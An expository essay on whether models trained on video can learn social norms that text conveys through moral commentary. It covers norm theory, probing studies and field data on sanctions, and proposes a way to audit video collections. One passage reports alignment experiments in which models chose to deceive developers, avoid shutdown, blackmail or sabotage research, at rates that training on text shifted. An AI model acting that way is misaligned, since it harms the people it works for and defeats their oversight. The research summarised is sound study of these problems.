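# Whether Video Conveys Social Norms Without the Moral Commentary Found in Text

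## What it would mean to learn a norm from video

Two video clips can look nearly identical but show different acts. In one, a man at a party takes his coat from a rack, puts it on and leaves. In the other, he does the same with another guest's coat. Anyone who knows whose coat it is will call the second act theft, or at best a mistake he ought to put right. The difference lies in who owns the coat, which depends on events before the clip began, and in a rule about other people's belongings that nobody in the room is likely to state.

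AI developers train models on very large amounts of video, and some of those models later control robots that work among people. It is unclear whether such a model could learn from footage that taking another guest's coat from a party is forbidden, and not just rare. A written account would probably say that a man "stole" the coat, a verb that expresses a moral judgement, while footage would only show him leaving with it.

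In the coat example, a learner has to work out a fact about the scene (whose coat it is) and know a norm (people do not take each other's coats without asking). It could do either one and fail at the other.

### Norms, sanctions and commentary

A social norm is a standard of conduct that members of a group share and maintain by expecting it of one another and responding when someone breaks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) counts rules against theft and promise-breaking as norms, along with rules about how close to stand to someone and how loudly to talk.

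Psychologists distinguish the descriptive norm, which is what most people in a group do in a given situation, from the injunctive norm, which is what the group approves or disapproves of. The two agree at the coat rack, but elsewhere they can differ. For example, commuters who cross against the light every morning may still scold a stranger for doing it in front of a child. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 2,671 participants, in which people revised their beliefs about what others approve of after learning how common a behaviour was. But those participants read about the frequencies in words and already knew a great deal about norms, so we can't assume the result holds for a model that has only the frequencies.

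A sanction is any response that rewards or punishes conduct, from a smile or a glare to exclusion. Moral commentary is words that state a rule, give a reason for it, or praise or blame conduct. "Put that back, it isn't yours" is both, while a glare is a sanction without commentary. Wordless video, meaning video without intelligible speech, captions or on-screen text, can therefore contain many sanctions and no moral commentary.

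### Two accounts of what a norm is

How much of a norm a camera can record depends on what a norm is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes that some theorists identify norms with recurrent, observable behaviour and others with beliefs and expectations.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) stays close to observable events by treating a norm as a pattern of sanctioning. It calls a behaviour normative when a "generically conventional pattern of sanctioning" encourages it or discourages its opposite. A pattern is conventional when people reproduce it because of precedent and not because it works better than the alternatives, as with saying "hello" on picking up the telephone. It is generic when it holds across much of a society, including among strangers. On this account, the norm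 against taking someone else's coat exists because people who have never met reliably protest, stare or fetch help when someone walks off with the wrong one, and they do so largely because people have responded that way before.

The same theory gives a formal condition for learning from sanctions. Write p(a | z(o, m)) for the probability that an actor performs action a on observing o, where m is the actor's memory and z is the mental state that the observation and the memory together produce. Now edit the memory so that at least one remembered instance of somebody doing a comes with a sanction s, and call the edited memory m′. The actor is sensitive to that sanction if

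p(a | z(o, m′)) < p(a | z(o, m))

An actor who remembers that an action drew disapproval is less likely to do it. This holds whether the actor was the target, saw someone else get glared at, or only heard about it afterwards.

Video can capture many sanctions, because they often happen in public and show in people's faces, their posture and who walks away. It may even have an advantage over text with what Leibo and colleagues call implicit norms, which a community cannot put into any standard wording, such as how far to stand from someone in conversation. Footage shows the distances people keep, even though they give different answers when asked what the right distance is.

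Sanctions are hard to recognize on video because convention determines what counts as one. Disapproval may take the form of a nervous laugh, a loud complaint, or gossip to a third party later, off camera. Leibo and colleagues describe how the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit hosts in northern Canada, misread their repeated warnings about displays of emotion until the hosts resorted to stronger ones. The researchers conjecture that newcomers to a population will adopt its norms by observing sanctions, but they assume a newcomer who can already tell which actions are sanctions and whose habits of prediction resemble everyone else's. Their formal actors also take in strings of symbols, whereas a model learning from video starts from pixels and has neither the ability to recognize sanctions nor the shared habits of prediction.

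The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, puts the norm in people's expectations. Take a rule R and a type of situation S in which interests conflict but everybody could gain from cooperating. R is a social norm in a population if a large enough part of that population meets these conditions:

- They know that R exists and applies to situations of type S.
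- They prefer to follow R, provided that they believe enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people need a further belief, that the others may also sanction them.

The coat rack fits fairly well. Each guest might like a better coat, and all of them do better if coats stay where their owners hung them. (Taking one is also a crime, and many people would think it wrong whatever anyone else did. Bicchieri separates legal and moral rules of that sort from social norms, which people follow conditionally.)

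On this view, a norm can exist even when there is little to film, because people may not enforce it or even follow it. Bicchieri gives the example of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and create a debt. Someone watching the village by day would see few favours exchanged and might conclude that the Ik had no norm of returning them, even though that norm is why they worked at night. Regular behaviour can also suggest a social norm where there is none. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, for example, and would do so whatever their neighbours did. When a prohibition works well, people rarely commit the forbidden act, and Bicchieri argues that an observer then cannot tell whether a prohibition or something else explains its absence without finding out what people believe and expect.

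If a norm is a pattern of sanctioning, a wide enough collection of footage could in principle contain most of it, though the learner would have to interpret which behavior counts as a sanction. If it is instead a set of mutual expectations, footage contains only evidence from which the learner has to infer them. That evidence is good for what people do but much weaker for what they think others ought to do.

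### How a model learns from video

Video pretraining means training a model on large amounts of video, usually to predict missing or future content, before training it for any specific task. The training software hides part of a clip, the model predicts the hidden part, and the software measures the error and adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. This repeats over millions of clips without human labels. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learned this way from more than a million hours of internet video. It predicts an abstract summary of the hidden part rather than its exact pixels.

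Such training rewards a model for learning whatever helps it predict footage. If an angry face regularly follows a certain kind of act, anticipating the face reduces the error, so training somewhat encourages the model to learn the link. But the training signal does not label the face as disapproval or the act as wrong, and rare events contribute little to the total error.

Some evidence suggests that existing video models miss social meaning. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) compared models' and people's judgements of which social scenes resemble each other. A language model that worked only from captions matched the human judgements more closely than any of the pretrained video models did. The paper suggests that video models, which are trained mainly to classify actions, may concentrate on movement and objects, while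 a caption can describe the social situation, as in "friends boxing for fun". After further training on human judgements, the video models accounted for part of those judgements that the captions did not. This suggests that the footage already contained usable social information, but that the models needed training on human judgements to use it.

Developers often use imitation to teach a model to act. They collect pairs of observations and actions and train the model to produce the action that the demonstrator took. Ordinary video shows what people did but not the commands a robot would need to do the same, so developers estimate the missing actions or add recordings from real robots. Nvidia's GR00T N1, a 2025 model for humanoid robots, combines human video with robot recordings. An agent that imitates well will tend to leave other people's coats alone if the people in its footage did, but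 it may not know that taking one is forbidden.

Most current systems that can answer questions about video are vision-language models, which take images or video together with text. Developers usually build them on a language model already trained on text, called the language backbone, because it can follow instructions and supplies general knowledge that would be hard to rebuild from footage. In *NormAct*, for example, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small model called NormPredictor to take a first-person image and write down the norm that applies. They started from Qwen3-VL, a 2025 vision-language model, and trained it further on images paired with written descriptions of the evidence and the norm. When such a model produces an objection to the man's taking the coat, the objection may come from its training on text. A common check is a blind test, which gives the model the question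 without the image or video to see how much it can still answer.

### Six abilities

"Learning the norm" can mean at least six things, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

1. Predict the usual conduct. Given a guest walking up to the rack, the model predicts that he will take a coat and leave.
2. Tell the forbidden from the merely unusual. Taking a stranger's coat is rare in footage, and so is putting one's own coat on back to front. Only one of them is a breach.
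3. Expect the right reaction to a breach. The owner protests at the theft, while a backwards coat gets a laugh.
4. Extend the rule to new cases and exceptions. It covers an umbrella in a stand or a telephone on a café table. It does not stop a cloakroom attendant, or a husband whose wife has asked him to fetch her coat.
5. Give the reason: the coat is somebody else's, and she has not agreed to lend it.
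6. Comply. The agent leaves the coat where it is, even when taking it would be the quickest way to finish a job.

An agent may know a norm without being able to give the reason for it, just as people keep a proper distance in conversation without being able to state the rule. Copying can also look like knowledge of a norm. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, placed language-model agents in a text-only community with one hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol in every message, and also gave the established members some harmless habits. The newcomers that followed the norm best also copied more of the habits. Such a learner can look compliant without distinguishing what the group enforces from what it happens to do.

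Compliance with a norm has to be tested separately. Zhao and colleagues built 550 simulated everyday scenes in which an agent could reach an ordinary goal by either following or breaking a norm that the instructions didn't mention. Some of the tasks concern other people's belongings. Three vision-language models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, planned the actions from first-person images. They reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%. Stating the rule in the prompt raised compliance to 63.8%, so the models still broke the norm in more than a third of trials.

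Ignorance of the rules does not explain most of that gap. A written description of the relevant objects and their positions, with no rule in it, raised Gemini 3 Pro's compliance from 21.6% to 67.1%. Giving it general norms from a database raised compliance only to 24.5%. Once told which facts in the scene mattered, the model could often supply the rule, presumably from text. Learning the rule becomes the harder part when the norm is new. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) invented arbitrary norms for a simulated community so that a model could not simply recall them. GPT-5.6 Sol finished its task without a breach in 44.0% of test episodes when it had to infer the norm from other agents' conduct and visible sanctions, and in 90.7% when it received the norm in words.

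### Three positions

Optimists hold that observation is enough to learn a norm, because people react visibly when someone breaks it. Humans do seem to learn many norms without anyone deliberately teaching them. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) describes a visitor to a foreign cafeteria with no signs on the walls. One diner carries a tray to the return point, another leaves a tray behind, and someone scolds the second diner. By then most visitors will have guessed the rule. Optimists can add that some norms, such as how far apart to stand in conversation, are easier to show than to write down.

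Sceptics reply that the same conduct can fit many rules. The diner who returned the tray may simply like a tidy table. Reactions narrow the possibilities, but a frown does not show which feature of the act provoked it. A learner with no prior grasp of ownership could conclude from the protest over the coat that the objection was to the colour, the time of day or the haste. Bicchieri's point about prohibitions also supports the sceptics, since the rules people follow most closely provide the fewest breaches to learn from.

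A third group thinks the contrast between video and text is overdrawn, because most internet video includes speech. The person in the cafeteria, for example, told the diner off in words. *VideoNorms* (2025), a collection of 15-second clips from American and Chinese television shows, labels each clip for whether the characters keep or break a norm and records both verbal and non-verbal evidence for the label. The group seems right about the data, so a model trained on video may still have been trained on moral commentary. If it learned a norm from the soundtrack, its success would not show that video conveys norms without commentary. A model that relied on the soundtrack may also fail to recognize unspoken disapproval. Wynn and colleagues point out that much everyday disapproval takes the form of silence, avoidance or a withdrawal of cooperation.

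## What text tells a language model about norms

Take the norm against reading a stranger's messages. On a crowded train it affects where people look, and hardly anyone mentions it aloud. In writing it turns up in at least six forms:

- A stated rule: "Don't read other people's texts over their shoulder."
- A reason: "She was writing to her doctor, and that was nobody else's business."
- Blame: "What kind of person reads a stranger's messages?"
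- An excuse: "I only looked because I thought it was my phone."
- Advice: "If you catch sight of somebody's screen, look away and don't bring it up."
- A story with consequences: a commuter sees on his neighbour's phone that the man has lost his job, tells him he is sorry to hear it, and the man gets up and moves to another carriage.

An excuse implies that the act needs one, since nobody makes excuses for something like reading a poster. The content of the excuse also hints at when the rule doesn't apply.

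The story about the commuter contains no rule and no blame. A reader has to infer from the man's move that the remark was unwelcome, much as a viewer would. Text also contains narration with no reaction, such as "She read the messages on her neighbour's phone until her stop." Wordless video has rough equivalents of narrated conduct and narrated reactions, but not of the other five forms, which are all commentary. How much a video model would miss therefore depends on how much of a language model's knowledge of norms comes from that commentary.

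Commentary and narration are hard to separate in practice because verbs such as "snooped", or "stole" in the coat example, imply a judgement. Deleting every explicit moral statement from a library would still leave many of these verbs.

Some text contains explicit judgements of people's conduct. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe something they did and other users judge whether they were in the wrong. Very little footage comes with such judgements. Language models have trained extensively on Reddit, including this forum, according to *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025). The paper uses the forum for a set of 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgements, or 32 per dilemma.

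### Evidence that models learn norms from text

An early attempt to measure this knowledge came from Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*. They studied BERT, a Google language model that had trained mainly on English books and Wikipedia. BERT can turn a sentence into a long list of numbers, an embedding, which one can treat as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The researchers looked for a direction in that space running from wrong to right, which they called the moral direction. They computed it as follows:

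1. They chose verbs that earlier work had placed as positive, neutral or negative, such as "help", "love", "lie" and "steal".
2. They put each verb into several questions, such as "Should I lie?", and averaged the embeddings of the questions.
3. They ran a principal component analysis on these averages, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. This direction is m.
4. They scored any new phrase, with embedding u, by its position along that direction (u · m), and rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1.

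The direction accounted for 25.64% of the variation among the embeddings, which the researchers conceded could seem low. They had also chosen verbs that ranged from good to bad, so it is not very surprising that the biggest difference among them was moral. More interestingly, the same direction gave sensible scores to phrases they had not used to compute it, and the scores correlated with people's answers in two user studies.

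Later models are far better at predicting norms, including ones as minor as those on the train. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours, such as belching, reading and talking on the phone, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 combinations. In a sample of 555 Americans, each person rated how appropriate the behaviour was in 50 of the combinations, on a scale from 0 to 9. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for every combination. Its estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and no participant's ratings came closer to the group's average. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each did better than at least 98% of the participants.

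The comparison favours the models because they predicted the average rating, while the people gave their own. Someone with strict views on chewing gum counts as inaccurate even if she knows that nobody shares them. Strimling and colleagues answer that a rating of appropriateness is largely a person's estimate of the shared standard, but they also suggest giving people the prediction task in future. The design can't support their claim that the models learned all this from language alone. The models were commercial products that also take images as input, and their developers had trained them further on human feedback. Text was probably still the main source.

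One way to check is to examine a base model, which has not yet gone through post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. None of the 14 had visual training, so the evidence concerns models that learned from text. The study used moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

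For each concern they fed the models short scenarios and recorded the internal activity at the last word. Subtracting the average activity for other scenarios from the average for, say, care scenarios gave a direction v that stood for care inside that model. They then took Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, recorded the model's activity h for each post, and computed the score v · h. If the model had learned something like the human category, posts about care should score differently from comparison posts. The measure of that difference was the standardized Wasserstein distance:

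W̃₁ = W₁ / σ

Here W₁ is the average distance one would have to move one group's scores to match the other's, and σ is the pooled standard deviation. A value of 0 means the two groups' scores have the same distribution.

All 35 combinations of the seven base models and five concerns showed a significant separation, with values from 0.16 to 0.71. At the low end, the two groups overlap heavily. Yu and colleagues reported each result at the layer where the separation was largest, which makes the figures look somewhat better than they would at a layer chosen in advance. Post-training increased the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B but reduced the separation for all five concerns in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers conclude that post-training rearranges a moral structure that pretraining has already produced.

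A model might respond to moral vocabulary without having any internal components specific to morality. When a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified", some internal components influence the answer. They could be responding to the moral content, to the fact that the sentence judges someone's conduct, or just to the word "morally". Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) sought to distinguish these possibilities in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, which covers 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

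They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a word or two, and kept 227 that human annotators agreed on. Some pairs differ morally ("comforting" or "mocking" a crying child at the playground). Some differ by another standard, such as etiquette ("greeting" or "avoiding" the host when you arrive at a party), prudence, taste or the quality of evidence. A third kind only describes better and worse things or situations, such as a good or bad harvest. Each phrase appeared once with the word "morally" after it and once without.

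The researchers found the components using activation patching. They ran the worse phrase through the model, but replaced the output of one attention head (a component that brings in information from earlier words) with its output for the better phrase. They then measured how much the model's answer changed. A head's share is its effect divided by the total for all heads. In earlier tests on moral phrases, the researchers had picked out ten heads per model that seemed specific to morality. They compared these heads' share on moral pairs with their share on pairs about manners or prudence. The ratio of the first to the second was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it, so the share was no larger on moral pairs.

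These heads are not specific to norms. Without the word "morally", they carried the same share for phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is in question. The features found with sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts, mostly tracked the word "morally". In one model, their average activity on moral phrases fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when "typically" replaced "morally" at the end. Wordless video would contain nothing to activate such features.

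This does not contradict Yu and colleagues, who had also used ordinary social norms as a comparison. A model can represent what kind of matter is at stake and still judge it with components that aren't specific to morality. When asked what a phrase was "a matter of", the models in the study by Liga and colleagues favoured the standard that the annotators had chosen 81 to 92% of the time. If judging a breach of manners takes no dedicated moral component, it is a little more plausible that a video model might get some way with a general representation of things going well or badly for people. Nobody has yet shown that a model can learn such a representation from footage.

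### Whether the commentary does the work

All these models trained on both commentary and narration, so their knowledge of norms could have come from either. Finding out which requires an experiment that changes the training text.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems. The baseline model got ordinary web text. Two others got the same text plus synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of their training data. The AIs behaved as their developers would want in one model's documents and did not in the other's. The researchers gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding a shutdown.

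| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the documents | Misaligned choices, scenarios from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

This is causal evidence that discourse in the training data affects a model's choices, at least on multiple-choice questions. Much of the effect also persisted after post-training. But the experiment varied discourse about AI, not about human norms, so it leaves open whether a model trained on less text about privacy would be less inclined to condemn the woman reading her neighbour's phone. It also doesn't separate the effect of commentary from the effect of descriptions of conduct, because the documents included both what the AI did and its reasons for rejecting the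 alternative.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) came closer to separating the two in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI assistant passes up an unethical shortcut, such as sabotaging a competing system. The model's average rate of misconduct in three similar tests (blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. They then used transcripts in which the assistant made the same choice but more often reasoned about its ethics and values. The best version of these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%.

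In a third set of training examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This set matched the best result from the transcripts with one twenty-eighth of the text, which suggests that commentary can change a model's conduct even when the training examples don't show that conduct. The result comes from a developer reporting on its own product, and again it concerns how an AI behaves. Claude had also already been trained on an enormous amount of moral commentary, so the added reasoning may have worked by drawing on that commentary. A model trained only on video would have no such commentary to draw on.

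Commentary is also less effective without examples. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a setting in which a model assigns ships to trade routes under a charter of seven rules. The models first trained on many documents about the charter, then on examples of the task that demonstrated five of the rules. The other two rules appeared only in the documents. Training on the documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller model. When the researchers replaced the documents that showed a model applying the two rules with descriptions of the same total length, the gain shrank in both models.

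They also found that examples of conduct can override a rule that a model has read about at length. When GLM-4.5-Air was given examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit always led to the same choice, it followed the charter in 90% of the cases where the two conflicted. Changing 2% of those examples to favour profit reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, which should worry anyone who judges an agent by what it can say about a norm.

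No published study appears to have run the most direct test for human norms, which would remove the moral commentary from a training corpus, keep the narrated conduct and then check what the model still knows. Such a study would be laborious but possible. Tice and colleagues built a filter that flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data as being about AI, and a filter for moral commentary would have to catch far more. Researchers would also need to rewrite verbs, turning "snooped through her phone" into "looked at the messages on her phone", and decide whether sentences like "he got up and moved to another carriage" may stay. If they stay, the corpus becomes something like a written transcript of wordless video, and a model that still knew the norms after training on it would support the view that video can convey them. Until somebody does this, the claim that models learn human norms mostly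 from commentary is a reasonable guess from experiments on AI conduct.

### What writers leave out

Text has its own weakness, because people rarely write down what everyone knows. Linguists call the resulting distortion reporting bias. For example, *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) reports that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in a large collection of digitized books. Writers mention a banana's colour mainly when it isn't the expected yellow. The guesses that language models of the time made about the colours of everyday objects matched the skewed frequencies in text better than they matched what people said the colours were. Models also trained on images did better, though some of the bias remained.

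Image captions also leave out details that people don't think worth mentioning, even though their writers are describing a picture. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in the image-and-text data behind several vision-language models. Someone who posts a photograph of a crowd at a match writes "at the game today!", not that 37 people are standing behind a field. The researchers explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers try to give as much information as the occasion calls for and no more. "A cat and a dog" is therefore a better caption than "a cat left of a dog" unless the position matters.

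The researchers searched the captions for words about position, number, time and negation, then checked samples by hand to see whether the captions used those words to describe the image. In LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion images and captions from the web, they estimated that only 0.1% of captions described a spatial relation and 0.1% contained a real negation. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2%. Openly available models scored an average of 54 points below people on tests of these four skills. Larger models, more data and translated captions from other languages did not close the gap, since people leave out the same things however many captions they write. Asking annotators explicitly for the missing information helped.

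Kamath and colleagues did not test social norms, and captions are only one kind of text, but two of the omissions, spatial relations and negation, look relevant. Personal distance is a spatial relation, and few people would write that two colleagues stood about a metre apart, though they might mention it if one stood uncomfortably close. Negation matters because following a prohibition mostly means not doing something, and a caption for a photo of a train carriage is unlikely to mention that nobody is reading another passenger's messages.

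Text is therefore a poor guide to how common a behaviour is, even where it is a good guide to what people approve of. Fiction and advice columns often describe people reading someone else's messages but rarely mention the commuters who look away every morning. This may explain one of the errors that Strimling and colleagues found in all four models. Americans rated the appropriateness of kissing at the movies 4.57 on average, and the models overestimated this by between 1.5 and 3 points. The researchers speculate that books and films often show romance in cinemas but rarely show the people in the next row, but they did not check this against the training data.

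Reporting bias cannot entirely prevent models from learning norms from text, because the same models did so well on hundreds of mundane combinations like writing on a bus. Writers also state the obvious when they expect readers not to know it, as in children's books, etiquette manuals and travel guides. A language model's training text probably describes how people in some countries stand closer together than people in others. It is less likely to describe how people stand closer in a lift, or move apart again when only two strangers are left, because they make those adjustments without thinking.

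## What to look for in the video

A camera above a post office counter records hundreds of people standing in line and stepping forward in turn, a routine that writers leave out. Occasionally it also records a man walking straight to the front, and perhaps a woman he passed tapping him on the shoulder. A model trained on this footage can learn about queueing only from the events recorded, and a developer can count those before training begins.

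### Norms that show and norms that don't

Any count has to start from a list of norms, because cameras pick up some of them much better than others.

| Norm | What the footage shows | What a viewer also has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Queueing | Who arrives when, who steps forward | Whether anyone was keeping a place for a friend |
| Personal distance | The gap between two people, who backs away | How well they know each other |
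| Taking turns in conversation | Who talks, who breaks off | Whom the question was meant for |
| Ownership | A girl rides off on a bicycle | Whose bicycle it is |
| Consent | A man photographs a stranger's child | Whether the parents agreed |
| Promises | A man spends Saturday on his sofa | That he promised on Tuesday to help a friend move |
| Honesty | A seller talks and a buyer nods | Whether the car really has had one owner |
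| Privacy | A woman opens a letter and reads it | Whose name is on the envelope |

Queueing, personal distance and turn-taking are visible in how people move, so even wordless video contains plenty of examples. Some are ambiguous, such as when a woman joins a man near the front of a queue. She may be pushing in or returning from the toilet, and a longer recording would usually show which.

A longer recording helps much less with norms about ownership, consent, promises, honesty and privacy. Whether someone has broken one of these norms usually depends on something people said, wrote or know, as with the coat at the party. A model learning them from wordless video would have to get most of its information from how people react.

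### How to audit a collection

Conversation analysts already have a method for logging such scenes. *A coding scheme for (dis)approval-relevant events involving the direct social sanctioning* (Küttner, Kornfeld and Zinken, 2023) is a manual for describing sanctions in filmed breakfasts, board games and car rides. It divides an episode into three moves: somebody does something, somebody else objects, and the offender responds. The coder works backwards from the objection, because the objection marks the earlier conduct as a problem. This makes sense for studying objections, but it leaves out compliance and the breaches that people let pass, which an audit also has to count.

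With that change, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Choose a handful of norms from across the table.
2. Sort the collection by source (home video, street cameras, television, tutorials) and draw clips at random from each.
3. Count every situation in which one of the chosen norms applies, including the many in which nothing happens.
4. Watch with the sound off. Note whether the conduct fits the norm or breaches it, and describe any reaction in physical terms, such as "turns round and steps back" and not "is annoyed".
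5. Watch again with sound. Write down any words that state a rule, give a reason, praise, blame or excuse, including words on the screen.
6. Record who filmed the clip and why, and whether the people in it knew.
7. Have several people who grew up in the culture shown do all this independently, then compare their entries.

Coders also need a "can't tell" option. Küttner and colleagues allow it only when nobody could tell from the recording, for instance because a face is out of shot, and not when the coder is merely unsure. In an audit, the share of "can't tell" entries is useful because it measures how often the recording doesn't show what a coder needs to decide.

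A board game example in the manual shows why it helps to watch the video twice, once with the sound off. Gabriel draws a card that lets him build two roads and reaches for the pieces. Gerald tells him to hold on, because he can't play the card until the next round. Gabriel puts the pieces back, and Gerald then restates the rule in general terms. With the sound off, a viewer sees Gabriel's hand go out and come back, which suggests that something was wrong with the move but doesn't show what it was.

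Clips also need to be long enough to include the reaction. In *The Sanctioning Dilemma*, Przepiorka and Berger (2016) had someone play music on a phone in a train car and timed how long passengers took to object, if any did. A 15-second clip, like those in *VideoNorms*, could easily include the music but miss the complaint.

*VideoNorms* found in a pilot that asking people to spot norms from scratch was slow and produced too many candidates, so it used Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro to draft entries for three annotators to correct. The annotators changed 18 to 26% of the fields for the American shows and 42 to 53% for the Chinese ones. All three agreed on 54.0% of the American items but only 14.2% of the Chinese. Using a model to draft entries therefore looks risky for cultures that its training data covers thinly. It is also unsuitable for estimating rates, because the annotators corrected what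 Gemini had listed and did not search for what it had missed. Choosing a short list of norms in advance avoids much of the difficulty of spotting them from scratch.

### How often people object

Field studies of people give some idea of what an audit will find. None of them tested a model that learns from video, but they measure how much relevant behavior there is to film.

For *Norm enforcement in the city*, Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012) broke one of two norms in each of 300 trials in the main metro station of Athens. In 150 trials, a team member stopped on the left side of an escalator, where passengers expect to walk, and blocked the person behind for about eight seconds. In the other 150, a team member dropped a ball of paper or a plastic bottle in a corridor while a single passenger walked a few metres behind. A colleague stood nearby and noted what the passenger did.

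On the escalator, 29 people (19.3%) insisted that the offender move. Another eight asked once and gave up when the offender, as instructed, ignored the first request. Only six (4%) objected to the litter. Across both norms, passengers enforced the rule in 11.7% of trials. These figures leave out glares and sighs, so a camera close enough to see faces would probably record more disapproval.

Passengers objected less often to littering than to blocking the escalator, even though littering bothered more people. In a separate survey at the station, 90.7% said that littering would bother them, compared with 45.5% for blocking the escalator. Among those who would be bothered but keep quiet, the most common reason was fear of retaliation. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis suggest that people who litter seem more likely to retaliate because they know the rule and evidently don't care, whereas someone standing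 on the wrong side of an escalator may not know the rule.

People confront each other more often when they are not strangers. Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, asked 257 people in the Netherlands every day for two weeks about conduct they found immoral or improper. The participants reported 1,507 violations by relatives, friends and colleagues as well as strangers. In the daily reports that covered their own response, which could include more than one action, they gossiped about the offender in 44.1% of cases, confronted the offender in 35.4% and avoided contact in 34.8%. When they were present at the violation, they confronted the offender in 42.6% of cases. These rates are not comparable with those from Athens because they come from people's own accounts of violations they noticed and disapproved of.

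Much of this punishment, especially gossip, would never appear in a video of the violation, and avoidance may appear only as an empty chair at lunch. Molho and colleagues also found that the more wrong participants judged an act to be, the more likely they were to gossip about or avoid the offender, and the less likely they were to confront them. A news report by idw, a German science news service, describes a field study in which bystanders reacted no more strongly to someone dumping a whole bag of rubbish than to someone dropping a coffee cup. A model that ranked norms by how often it saw people object could therefore badly misjudge their seriousness.

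Reactions also depend on who breaks the norm and where. NYU Abu Dhabi's *The Unexpected Outcomes of Direct and Indirect Punishment* describes an experiment in which bystanders were nearly five times as likely to chide a woman for littering as a man, although the offender's sex made no difference in Athens. The magazine The Psychologist summarizes research in several cities in which bystanders intervened less often when littering was staged in places that were already dirty. In *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, people reported more gossip in countries where gossip was considered a more appropriate response (a correlation of 0.60 between countries). Footage from one city may therefore be a poor guide to the sanctions in another.

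In conversation, people are much less likely to reproach someone who gives an excuse. *To err is human but to persist is diabolical* (2024) examines 103 moments in recorded American and Italian conversations when somebody departed from what was expected, such as by ignoring a question or turning down an offer. Listeners reproached 21% of the speakers who explained themselves and 80% of those who did not. The researchers deliberately collected extra reproaches, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary life, but the gap between them is informative. A student who missed an event the night before says that she was writing a paper, and the conversation moves on. Without the words, a viewer would see people accept one refusal and protest a similar one, with no visible reason for the difference.

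Moral commentary is also uncommon in speech. In *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (2023), Atari, Mehl and colleagues recorded 542 people in the United States with devices that switched on automatically at intervals through the day. Trained assistants marked 4.7% of the 50,961 transcribed snippets as moral. People in a separate survey guessed that morality came up in about 21.5% of their conversations.

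Even 4.7% is probably too high an estimate of how often people comment on conduct, because the coders counted expressions of affection and disgust, including "I love you too sweet pea." But they may not have counted remarks about manners, such as "The queue starts back there." The samples were also unusual: adults in a meditation study, breast cancer patients and their partners, people who had recently separated, and older adults.

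Atari and colleagues also applied a trained classifier to 111,886 Facebook posts and found moral language in 2.2% of them. Everyday text can contain as little moral talk as everyday speech. The advantage of text probably comes from sources like advice columns and forums where people go to judge conduct.

### Ten thousand queues

A made-up example shows what such rates do to a collection. Suppose it contains N = 10,000 filmed queue situations, somebody pushes in in a share b = 2% of them, and a share r = 10% of those breaches draw a reaction that the camera catches. The number of sanctioned breaches is

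N × b × r = 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 20

Besides these 20 breaches, there are 180 that nobody visibly minds and 9,800 cases of compliance. If people visibly objected to breaches at the Athens rate for littering instead of 10% of the time, the number would fall from 20 to 8. At the rate for escalators, it would rise to about 39.

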